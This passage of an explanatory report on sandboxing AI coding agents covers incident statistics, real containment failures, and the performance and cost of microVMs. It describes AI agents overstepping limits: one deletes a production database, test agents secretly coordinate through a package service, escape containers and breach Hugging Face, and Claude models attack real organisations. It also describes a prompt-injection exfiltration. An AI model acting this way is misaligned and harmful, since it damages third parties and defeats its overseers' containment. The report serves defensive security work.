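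| 1,700 scenarios (Siren with all three mitigations) | About 0.2% |

To show with the same confidence that a rate is below one in a thousand, a researcher would need about 3,000 clean runs. These limits are optimistic because they assume independent runs. Dhuri's 30 runs came from three agents and five repositories, so one easy repository counts six times. The 4 crossings in 60 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 16%, and Claude Code's 20 clean runs don't prove that it is safer than the two agents that crossed twice each.

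How much a low rate matters depends on how often the opportunity arises. If a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, one in 100 offers the kind of temptation that Siren does, and the agent misuses it 1% of the time, the company should expect about one misuse a month. If ten sessions a month encounter a planted instruction that works 0.1% of the time, the first success would take about eight years on average. But an attacker who targets the company can try repeatedly, and 1,000 independent attempts at that rate have a 63% chance of at least one success.

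Failures also cluster, because thousands of sessions run the same model. An attacker who finds a prompt that works 24 times in 25 can send it to every employee.

The rate of incidents depends heavily on which sessions are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three of the four cases, a rate of one in 47,000. The second rate is much closer to what an operator needs because it excludes most of the sessions in which the agent had no way to do harm.

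## Incidents in which isolated agents leaked data or got out

Unlike controlled tests, these incidents show which barriers failed in systems that companies were actually running. Some are attacks or accidents, and others are flaws that researchers reported to the vendor. In several cases, the container or virtual machine worked as designed, but the data left through a route that somebody had opened on purpose.

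### A forgotten token at PocketOS

In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and wiped out the production database in about nine seconds.

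The agent used a token it had found in a file. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the file was unrelated to the task and that the company had created the token only to manage web domains. When critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. An agent with the user's permissions has access to any token in a file the user can read, whether or not anyone intended it to.

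Railway agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token was on the user's machine and gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Neither Crane nor Railway describes a container around the agent. The relevant barrier was the separation between staging and production, but the token worked in both. Crane later quoted the agent as saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but a token limited to staging would have kept a wrong guess from affecting production.

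Off-site backups saved the company. Crane at first reported losing three months of reservations, because the volume's ordinary backups seemed to have disappeared with it. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent called did not. Railway has since extended the delay to every deletion and to the backups.

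This case is a fairly good test of omission and supports the principle, since the agent could not have made that request without the token. But running the agent in a container would not necessarily have removed the token. The Daily WTF's writer assumes that PocketOS kept it in its code, in which case a container that mounted the project would have included it. Blocking access to Railway might also have prevented the request, though a task in a staging environment hosted there probably needs some access. The case also resembles Dhuri's test with a stray token, which OpenCode usually used unless given a rule against it.

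### Files leaving Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had much stronger isolation. It ran code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel. The user chose a folder to share, and their credentials stayed on the host. A proxy limited outgoing traffic to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work.

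An outside report showed how an attacker could still get files out of the virtual machine. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated. The virtual machine's boundary held, so only files the user had shared were at risk.

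The company now treats approval of a destination as permission to use everything the service there can do. Its new proxy accepts a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so a key supplied by an attacker no longer works. This differs from a credential proxy, which keeps the real key away from the agent.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This placement is a weakness because an agent that gained root in the guest could presumably interfere with the proxy. The hypervisor does not protect guest processes from each other.

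Anthropic says that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that its own proxy was the part that failed. The company is reporting on its own record, but the difference is plausible because many attackers have spent years testing the widely used components and far fewer people have examined a new proxy.

Isolation also made leaks harder to detect. Corporate customers asked why their security software could not inspect activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine kept that software out along with everything else. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but this is slower than live monitoring. Even a complete log may not help much, because a leak through an approved service looks like a successful, authorized request.

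### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

Claude Code asks the user whether to trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project run code before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a developer would download someone else's project to review a proposed change. At startup, Claude Code would read the project's settings file and run a hook defined there before showing the question.

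The harness itself ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine with no sandbox involved, and hooks run outside the shell sandbox in any case. The code would have had the developer's permissions, so it could have reached the cloud credentials in the home directory. Anthropic fixed this by making the harness wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Users still have to judge whether to trust a folder, which is not easy when they are opening it to find out what it contains.

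If the whole agent, including its harness, had run inside a container that held only the project, the hook would have run there too and found no cloud credentials.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

On July 20, 2026, Pillar Security published seven sandbox escapes in four coding products: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Karliner (2026), in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, writes that the agent almost never broke the sandbox directly. It wrote a file, contacted a background service or influenced some other input, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. In one case, the agent could edit the project's Python environment, which another program then ran. Another escape used the code editor's settings folder.

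The filesystem limits worked as intended, since the agent wrote only where it had permission. The boundary failed when a program with the developer's full permissions used the agent's files as its own. A microVM that shares the real project folder with the host has the same problem, and a stronger hypervisor would not solve it. Giving the agent a private copy of the project helps, provided somebody reviews the changes before running them.

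Pillar sells tools for securing agents, and Karliner's article ends by recommending them, so the company benefits if readers believe sandboxes are not enough. But Docker, which sells sandboxes, gives a similar warning about what agents write into shared folders, so the article's general point has support from outside Pillar.

Karliner says the vendors confirmed more than nine vulnerabilities across the seven cases. The article doesn't quote their replies or list their fixes, so it is a poor guide to which products are still exposed. Pillar's researchers found the escapes by hand over several months. They showed that the escapes work but did not report anyone using them against a customer.

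### The shared package service in OpenAI's tests

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The case involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. The internal model did most of the damage.

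According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, each run had its own container, with a shell and tools for installing software. OpenAI controlled the network separately. The containers had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a service from the software company JFrog that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory fetched the packages from the internet for them. Many runs logged in with the same credential.

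Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another could therefore all write to Artifactory, a package service with internet access. They had begun to take advantage of this two months earlier, in training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and eventually they were using the package service as a message board. The shared credential allowed all of this, so the agents didn't need an exploit.

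By May 26, agents had also used information from the board to help find a flaw that made Artifactory send requests to the internet on their behalf. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who later had to respond did not learn how significant this was.

Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which went down on July 4. While restoring it, OpenAI discovered the compromise, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known flaw. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

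### From the container to Hugging Face

The repair lasted about a day. On July 8 agents reached the internet through Artifactory again and built a new message board. On July 9 an agent gained root access to the virtual machine that hosted its container, and a second agent did the same that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got out through flaws in Artifactory instead.

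On the same day, the container failed, the network block stopped a direct attempt, and the block was then bypassed through the service that the network had to allow.

Once online, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tasks. On July 10 one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Between July 11 and July 13 the agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers. They gained root access to at least one server, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to a connected Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers and are managed together. They got from one compromised container to several clusters in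 less than 13 hours.

Some barriers outside OpenAI limited the agents. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials from one Hugging Face server, but they covered only that server and its container, and the system denied the agent's requests for more. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, where they became root in the customer's container and used it to relay traffic. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform and isolation were not compromised. Hugging Face's private network was less effective, because the agents found credentials for it and used them to reach protected code.

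The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that won't give up on an impossible task has a reason to look for any way out, so it may find gaps that an ordinary agent would miss.

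### Detection on July 19

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, from a cloud-hosted secrets management service.

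The agents also escaped from a container in that time. The machine running one of Artifactory's containers had a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. Agents retrieved the public exploit, adapted it and became root on the machine, which let them move through the connected systems. They also became administrators of an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster. The container they escaped held the package service rather than an agent, and OpenAI says the escape played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The escape still shows that agents can break out of a container through the kernel it shares with its host, although in this case the flaw was already known and the operator had left it in place.

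On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and OpenAI disclosed its role the following day.

The August report shows that monitoring raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, but the response didn't close off the agents' routes. OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some early signals. The report contradicts Jason Keirstead, the security executive who criticized OpenAI's use of a package proxy. He told The Stack in July that there appeared to be no monitoring of the environment beyond recordings of the models' output.

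### Whether the sandbox design was at fault

OpenAI (2026) first described its test environment as "highly isolated" and traced the escape to an unknown flaw in the package service. The Stack concluded from OpenAI's account so far that the sandbox design "was not the problem". It also presented Bhardwaj's case for microVMs as a description of OpenAI's approach.

The August report partly supports this. Agents got onto the internet through the package service on July 8, the day before any of them is known to have gained root access in the surrounding virtual machine. A microVM around each agent would not have blocked that route.

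But the agents were running in containers, and at least two of those containers failed to hold them on July 9. On July 20 OpenAI ordered every workload in that research environment to use a microVM, which suggests that many had not been using one. OpenAI had also chosen to let isolated agents share a package service that they could write to and that could reach the internet.

OpenAI also says that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Testing can show that a sandbox stops the attacks that were tried, but not that it would stop attacks nobody knew about. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a later Artifactory release lists eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

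The changes OpenAI made address several failures at once.

| Barrier | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Container around each run | Agents became root in the surrounding virtual machine on July 9 | High-risk and untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine |
| Outbound network controls | Stopped a direct attempt on July 9, but not traffic through the package service | Two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster |
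| Package service | Gave agents internet access from May 26 and again from July 8 | Removed from this research environment |
| Separation between runs | Failed from May, when agents began leaving notes in the package service | Message-board storage disabled, then the service removed |
| Container around the package service | Agents escaped on July 19 through a published kernel flaw | Affected cluster rebuilt; more isolation for software that processes model output |
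| Response to alerts | Staff let a run continue in June and restarted evaluations in July | Severe alerts page staff at any hour; they should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

The two network layers matter more than the new sandboxes for preventing a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. With both layers in place, an agent that takes over one service should still face a separate control that neither the agent nor the service can change. OpenAI also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through other systems, except for a service that supplies cached pages when a task needs them. The virtual machines mainly protect OpenAI's own hosts if an agent gains root access.

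The report describes no escape through a hypervisor. This is only weak evidence that hypervisors can contain such models, because the agents had an easier way out.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is probably optimistic, since the company improved its monitors knowing how the incident had unfolded. OpenAI also found that the instructions and harness ChatGPT uses could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A developer's coding agent is therefore much less likely to behave like these test agents, though it may well have the same kind of package service.

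### An open network in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environment. It was supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told so in the prompt, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

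The relevant barrier was missing rather than broken, so a stronger container or a microVM would have made no difference. The models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login, and did not need advanced techniques.

The damage differed from case to case:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
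- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used to go further. PyPI's own defenses removed the package.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

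In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 also came to recognize that its target was real but did not stop. Mythos 5 concluded early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The false statement in the prompt made this easier to believe. If an operator tells an agent that it has no network access without checking that this is true, the statement adds no barrier and may remove the agent's reason to be careful.

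Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review began. Four days later, it told the affected organizations it could reach. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside suppliers. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, it did not commit to air-gapped tests, which have no connection to outside networks. Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture told CRN that air-gapping "isn't optional anymore". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its AI work, then resumed most of it under new safeguards.

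In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior fits what people intend. But in a later update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The update also mentions a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no network barrier to fail.

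### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases don't show how often isolation fails, because each became public for its own reason. Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views, but the public would not have heard about a company that quietly restored its database. People reported the Cowork and Claude Code flaws to Anthropic, while Pillar's researchers went looking for escapes.

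Undetected cases, however, make incidents look rarer than they are. The first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's own search missed some transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. It found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only after discovering this gap in August. Victims without such transcripts will probably overlook more break-ins than Anthropic did.

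The layers can't be ranked by strength from these cases either. Proxies and shared services failed more often than hypervisors did, but agents use them constantly, and an attacker doesn't need to break a virtual machine's isolation when an approved route is open. The list of what an agent can contact deserves at least as much scrutiny from operators as the choice of sandbox.

### The European Commission's inquiries

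The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have also become a test of European law. In October 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the EU's AI Office had asked companies for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the two companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the office judged insufficient.

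The European Commission could open formal investigations in December or wait until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they affected organizations in the EU. A company that broke the AI Act's rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

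The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other systems. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. As of December 6, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

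## Measured costs in speed, memory and money

After its July incident, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM. Moving to a microVM usually slows a coding agent only slightly, because the agent spends much of each task waiting for its model. The larger overhead is memory, which a microVM tends to hold for as long as the task runs. The published measurements come from different machines, tasks and baselines, so they don't give a single overhead figure for each layer of isolation.

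### Starting a sandbox

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, timed a trivial command on a workstation with six cores and 8 GB of memory. The command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, their OS-level sandbox, which accounted for about 5 of them. Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but they did not measure these. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report that microVMs start more slowly than containers on the platform where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, but they give no times.

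Docker's start-up time of about a quarter of a second hardly matters if the agent keeps one container for the whole task. The median container on DeepSeek's platform lasts 17.4 minutes, about 4,000 times as long. But if the harness starts a new sandbox for every command, at 30 commands a minute, start-up would take about 8 seconds of each minute with Docker and less than 0.2 seconds with Sandlock.

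Wang and Zheng argue for lighter isolation because these calls are short and frequent. A lightweight sandbox around each command also lets the developer set different limits for different steps, such as allowing network access during a package installation but not during the test run that follows. In ten checks of file, network and resource limits, Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its rules required.

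Sandlock offers weaker protection than a microVM because it relies on the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. When hostile customers share a machine, they write, "a microVM remains the right answer". An operator could also combine the two by running each task in its own microVM and each command within it in a light sandbox.

DeepSeek avoids the start-up delay for its shortest jobs by reusing containers that are already running. However, each job then depends on how well the platform cleaned up after the previous one.

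Loading a container's files can take far longer than creating the isolation boundary. Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers across ten servers, using real tasks whose images ran to several gigabytes. The batch took over 60 minutes when each server downloaded complete images first, and about 35 minutes when the servers fetched only the data that programs read. In the images they sampled, programs read only 4–13% of the data. Changing how images load may therefore speed up agent startup more than choosing a weaker boundary would.

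### Files, network connections and system calls

Maiti reports that in the hospital technology company's agent fleet, gVisor adds about 2–5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model takes 500–3,000 milliseconds to reply. Reading files in sequence takes about 20–40% longer with gVisor. Maiti describes no benchmark behind these numbers, and the fleet was still moving to the architecture that included gVisor, so the figures are best read as estimates.

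The network delay is negligible, at no more than 1% of even the fastest reply. Maiti also dismisses the file overhead, because reading files doesn't delay the model's reply. That reasoning is less convincing for a coding agent, which may wait for a build that reads thousands of files. If reading files took up a tenth of the build time, gVisor would lengthen the build by about 2–4%.

A virtual machine can be faster than a container for some operations. *ParaCell*, by Wu and colleagues, timed a simple system call on an AMD server at 96 nanoseconds in a container with its own virtual machine and 404 nanoseconds in an ordinary container. The host kernel's defenses against processor side channels were on, and they slow every system call from an ordinary container. A virtual machine's guest kernel handles most calls itself, so those defenses slow a call only when the virtual machine exits to the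 host.

Programs that jump around in memory ran up to 50% slower in a virtual machine than in an ordinary container because of the second page table. An agent's builds and tests may include both kinds of work, so these results don't predict how much slower or faster a particular task will run.

### Virtual machines inside rented virtual machines

The speed penalty can be much larger when the microVM runs inside a rented virtual machine, because every VM exit passes through the cloud provider's hypervisor, which adds two switches between systems. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which this nesting cut I/O throughput by a factor of up to 4.3 and made containers take 114% longer to start.

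The ParaCell paper's own tests show a similar problem with page faults, which occur when a program touches memory that the kernel has not yet supplied. ParaCell avoids hardware virtualization by running the guest's kernel with ordinary user privileges. A container in a conventional virtual machine took about 1.5 times as long as ParaCell to handle a page fault on bare metal, and about 14 times as long when both systems ran inside another virtual machine.

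The effect on a whole task was smaller. Wu and colleagues timed the tool calls in a set of agent tasks and assumed that model replies and agent start-up took 60% of the total time. Under that assumption, conventional nested machines took about 33% longer than ParaCell. When the host supplied memory in 2-megabyte pages instead of the usual 4-kilobyte ones, the difference fell to about 1% because larger pages cause fewer faults.

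Large pages use more memory, however, because the host must supply a whole page even if the guest uses only part of it. In coding tasks with Claude Code, 2-megabyte pages wasted 23.3% of memory on average. An operator who rents virtual machines may therefore have to choose between slower agents and fewer agents per machine. Renting bare metal avoids the nesting penalty but costs more, which helped discourage Tencent from using microVMs.

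### How many sandboxes fit on one server

The best data on sandbox density come from DeepSeek, which published measurements of its production platform in September 2026. One cluster has nearly 160 servers and about 250 terabytes of memory. It runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and about 380,000 at once at its peak.

About 90% of these sandboxes average no more than 5% of the processor time they requested, because they are usually waiting for the model. DeepSeek can therefore allocate far more processor time than it has, but a waiting sandbox still holds its memory. The median lifetime is 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, and about 1% of each last more than three hours.

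Huang and colleagues report that a single server stably ran at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. If the servers tested had the cluster's average amount of memory, that is about 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM.

The fourfold difference may partly reflect different workloads as well as microVM overhead. DeepSeek uses containers mainly for software engineering and general tool use, and microVMs for work such as security tasks, which may need more memory under any kind of isolation. In a one-day sample, the peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, a ratio of two to one. Nobody has published a test that ran the same DeepSeek tasks in both and counted how many fit.

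DeepSeek's containers also run in groups inside full virtual machines, much as Docker Desktop's containers do on a laptop. The figure of 3,200 therefore already includes hardware-level isolation, and the comparison is between isolating each group at that level and isolating each agent at that level.

### Why microVMs waste memory

If 100 agents on one server read the same Python library, containers that share the same image files let the kernel keep one copy in its page cache for all of them. If each agent runs in its own microVM, each guest kernel caches its own copy and the host kernel may cache another when it reads the disk image, so the server could hold 101 copies in memory.

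Memory that a guest has finished using is also hard to recover. When a test run ends, the guest's kernel marks the memory as free, but the host can't detect this and keeps it assigned to the guest. The guest also tends to keep old file data in its cache, because it usually has more memory than it needs.

To avoid duplicate copies, DeepSeek maps the read-only image files directly into each guest, so all guests share the host's copy. To recover unused memory, it has each guest's kernel drop file data that no program has touched for a while, then report its free memory to the host. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Firecracker with a real agent-training workload, on servers with 192 cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory.

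Direct mapping cut peak memory use by 40.2%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Dropping and reporting unused memory left the peak largely unchanged, but reduced total memory use over the run by 21.2% without significantly increasing processor use. Using both methods gave the lowest memory use overall. Direct mapping suits read-only images better than large disks, because the guest needs memory to keep track of everything mapped. Tracking a 128 GB disk would take 2 GB of the guest's memory.

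Sharing files between guests may also open a small side channel, the kind of risk that led Amazon to turn off page merging. DeepSeek's guests share only read-only image data, but one guest might still infer from timing which files another has used. An operator with hostile customers could limit sharing to guests of the same customer, but this would reduce the savings.

### Reclaiming memory while the agent waits

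Two research systems save more memory by using information about what the agent is doing. *Tide* (Wu et al.) gives the harness and each tool call separate regions of a Firecracker guest's memory. The host can move the harness's region to disk when the harness starts a long wait for the model, and it discards a tool's region when that tool exits. An ordinary host can't distinguish these cases, so it may waste time saving a finished tool's data.

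*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shuts down the whole sandbox between actions when memory runs short. It keeps the agent's files and history outside the sandbox, then builds a new sandbox for the next action. It doesn't save running processes, so it keeps the sandbox running if the agent still needs a background server or an open shell. In tests on software engineering tasks, 93.4% of the points between actions were safe for a shutdown.

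| Technique | Memory saved | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping of image files (DeepSeek) | 40.2% of peak use | Higher peak processor use | Agent training on Firecracker |
| Dropping and reporting unused memory (DeepSeek) | 21.2% of use over time | No significant processor cost | Same workload |
| Separate regions for harness and tools (Tide) | 34–45% of use over time, not counting memory in use at the start | 1–5% more harness time | Six recorded tasks in each of three harnesses, on Firecracker |
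| Shutting down idle sandboxes (TenonAgent) | 33.6 GiB over about 397 shutdowns | 805 seconds in total | Live software engineering agents on a machine with four virtual cores and 8 GB |

These savings can't be added together, because each study starts from a different baseline. For example, Tide's baseline already reported free memory to the host. Tide also had only one recorded run of each task in each harness. It requires changes to the guest kernel, Firecracker and the harness, while DeepSeek's remedies are much easier to adopt because they use existing Linux features.

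On average, each TenonAgent shutdown freed about 87 MiB and took about two seconds, which is worthwhile only when memory is scarce. On Firecracker hosts limited to 8–16 GB, agents succeeded in only 20–70% of attempts without memory control, compared with all attempts under TenonAgent. TenonAgent also finished about two to five times as fast as runs under the best failure-free fixed limit on the number of agents. With eight virtual cores and 16 GB, one container workload took 9.3 minutes under TenonAgent and 9.6 minutes without memory control.

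### Crowded servers and misleading timings

Running many agents on one server can also change their results. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents in containers on an Amazon server with 64 cores and 128 GB of memory. In some tasks, the agent had to make a program faster, which meant timing each version. If another agent takes processor time during a test, the agent may discard the faster version.

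To measure the distortion, Li and colleagues scored the same finished programs again under different sharing policies. When the server admitted new agents until it reached a set level of use, scores changed by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. Their scheduler, TideSand, holds back the model's reply until the server has enough capacity for the next tool call. With TideSand, scores changed by 4% on average. Across all workloads, it completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved all the resources each agent requested.

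DeepSeek saw a milder form of the problem when a chess program took 45.2% longer per step while other work used half the server's capacity. Giving the chess program priority and keeping unrelated work off the same physical core reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. This interference affects both containers and microVMs because they share the processor with other work, so a stronger boundary alone won't fix it.

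### The sandbox's share of the bill

Li and colleagues also calculated how much of an agent's total cost goes to the sandbox's processor time and memory. They ran three OpenAI models at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, excluding tasks that need graphics processors. The last column below shows a hypothetical case in which stronger isolation quadruples the sandbox's cost.

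| Model | Sandbox's share of total cost | Sandbox cost per $1 spent on the model | Total cost if the sandbox cost four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 16.4% | $0.20 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.5% | $0.50 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.2% | $2.88 | 3.2 times |

Isolation's share of the bill is largest for GPT-6 Luna, whose listed price per token is a twentieth of GPT-6 Sol's. Model prices have also fallen much faster than server prices. Among models that solve at least half the tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the cheapest released in November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens, while the cheapest from July 2026 costs about $0.11. Amazon's prices for container computing barely changed. Isolation's share will probably grow even if isolation gets no more expensive.

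The fourfold increase is a pessimistic estimate because it takes DeepSeek's highest densities at face value. It also applies only to operators who pack idle sandboxes together. Customers who rent a fixed number of cores and gigabytes pay for them whether or not the agent uses them, so a microVM would cost them more only if it required extra memory or running time.

### A break-even example

An operator can compare the cost of a microVM with the losses it might prevent. Assume that a server costs $10 an hour, that it can hold either 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, and that a session lasts 17 minutes:

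Extra cost per session = $10 × (1/800 − 1/3,200) × 17/60 ≈ $0.0027

If a successful escape would cost $1 million, the microVM pays for itself when it lowers the chance of an escape by at least $0.0027 / $1,000,000, or about 3 in a billion, per session. If an escape would cost $10,000, the required reduction is about 3 in 10 million.

The result doesn't depend much on the fourfold density ratio. If the one-day peaks of 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs represented full servers, the ratio would be only two to one, but the extra cost would again be about $0.0027 because it also depends on how many sandboxes share each server.

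The number of sessions makes a large difference to the total.

| Number of sessions | Extra server cost per year | $1 million losses it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a month | About $320 | One in about 3,100 years |
| 3 million a day | About $2.9 million | About three a year |

The $10 price is an assumption, not a figure from DeepSeek. The example also assumes that the operator keeps every server full, that the same tasks could run in either kind of sandbox, and that the operator cares only about average losses. A small company that would go bankrupt from a $1 million loss should be willing to pay more than the average loss would justify.

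Only losses that the microVM would prevent count toward the break-even figure. A microVM would not have stopped the file theft from Claude Cowork, because the data left through an approved service. DeepSeek already runs each group of containers inside a virtual machine, so replacing the containers with microVMs would mainly protect agents from others in the same group. Nobody has measured how much replacing containers with microVMs lowers the chance of a loss per session. But the break-even threshold is only 3 in a billion, so even a small improvement would probably meet it for code from hostile strangers.

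For a small operator, engineering may cost far more than servers. Suppose that maintaining microVMs takes a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. Over 120,000 sessions a year, this adds $0.33 per session, about 125 times the server cost. To justify that expense, the microVM would have to lower the chance of a $1 million loss by about 1 in 3 million per session. A ready-made service could cost less because many customers would share the engineering.

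The calculation also leaves out storage. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 82.8 terabytes of environment files and its microVMs used 50.9 terabytes, all held on a separate storage system. Both kinds of sandbox need much of this storage, so only the difference between them would count. An operator would also have to add the cost of any slowdown from nesting, or of renting bare metal to avoid it.

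## What isolation does to an agent's usefulness: surveys, usage data and product tests

Server costs matter most to companies that run thousands of sandboxes. For a developer with one laptop, the main drawbacks of isolation are setup time and the tasks the agent can no longer do. Isolation can also make an agent more useful, because a developer who trusts the boundary can let the agent work alone.

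### Who uses a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, only 26 (38.2%) were running them in an isolated environment. Another seven had tried one and stopped, and 35 had never used one.

The survey was small and informal. Prasakis recruited people through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Even with a random sample of 68, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 50%. Prasakis expects real use to be well below 38%, since the respondents knew more about security than most developers. But seven of the 35 who had never used an isolated environment said the sandbox built into their agent was enough. If all seven had it switched on, counting them would bring the share among these respondents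 to nearly half.

The 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox could give more than one reason. Twenty-one had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Only four had looked into sandboxing and found it too difficult. Prasakis wanted to learn which usability barriers hold back adoption, but usability doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for people who have never tried a sandbox.

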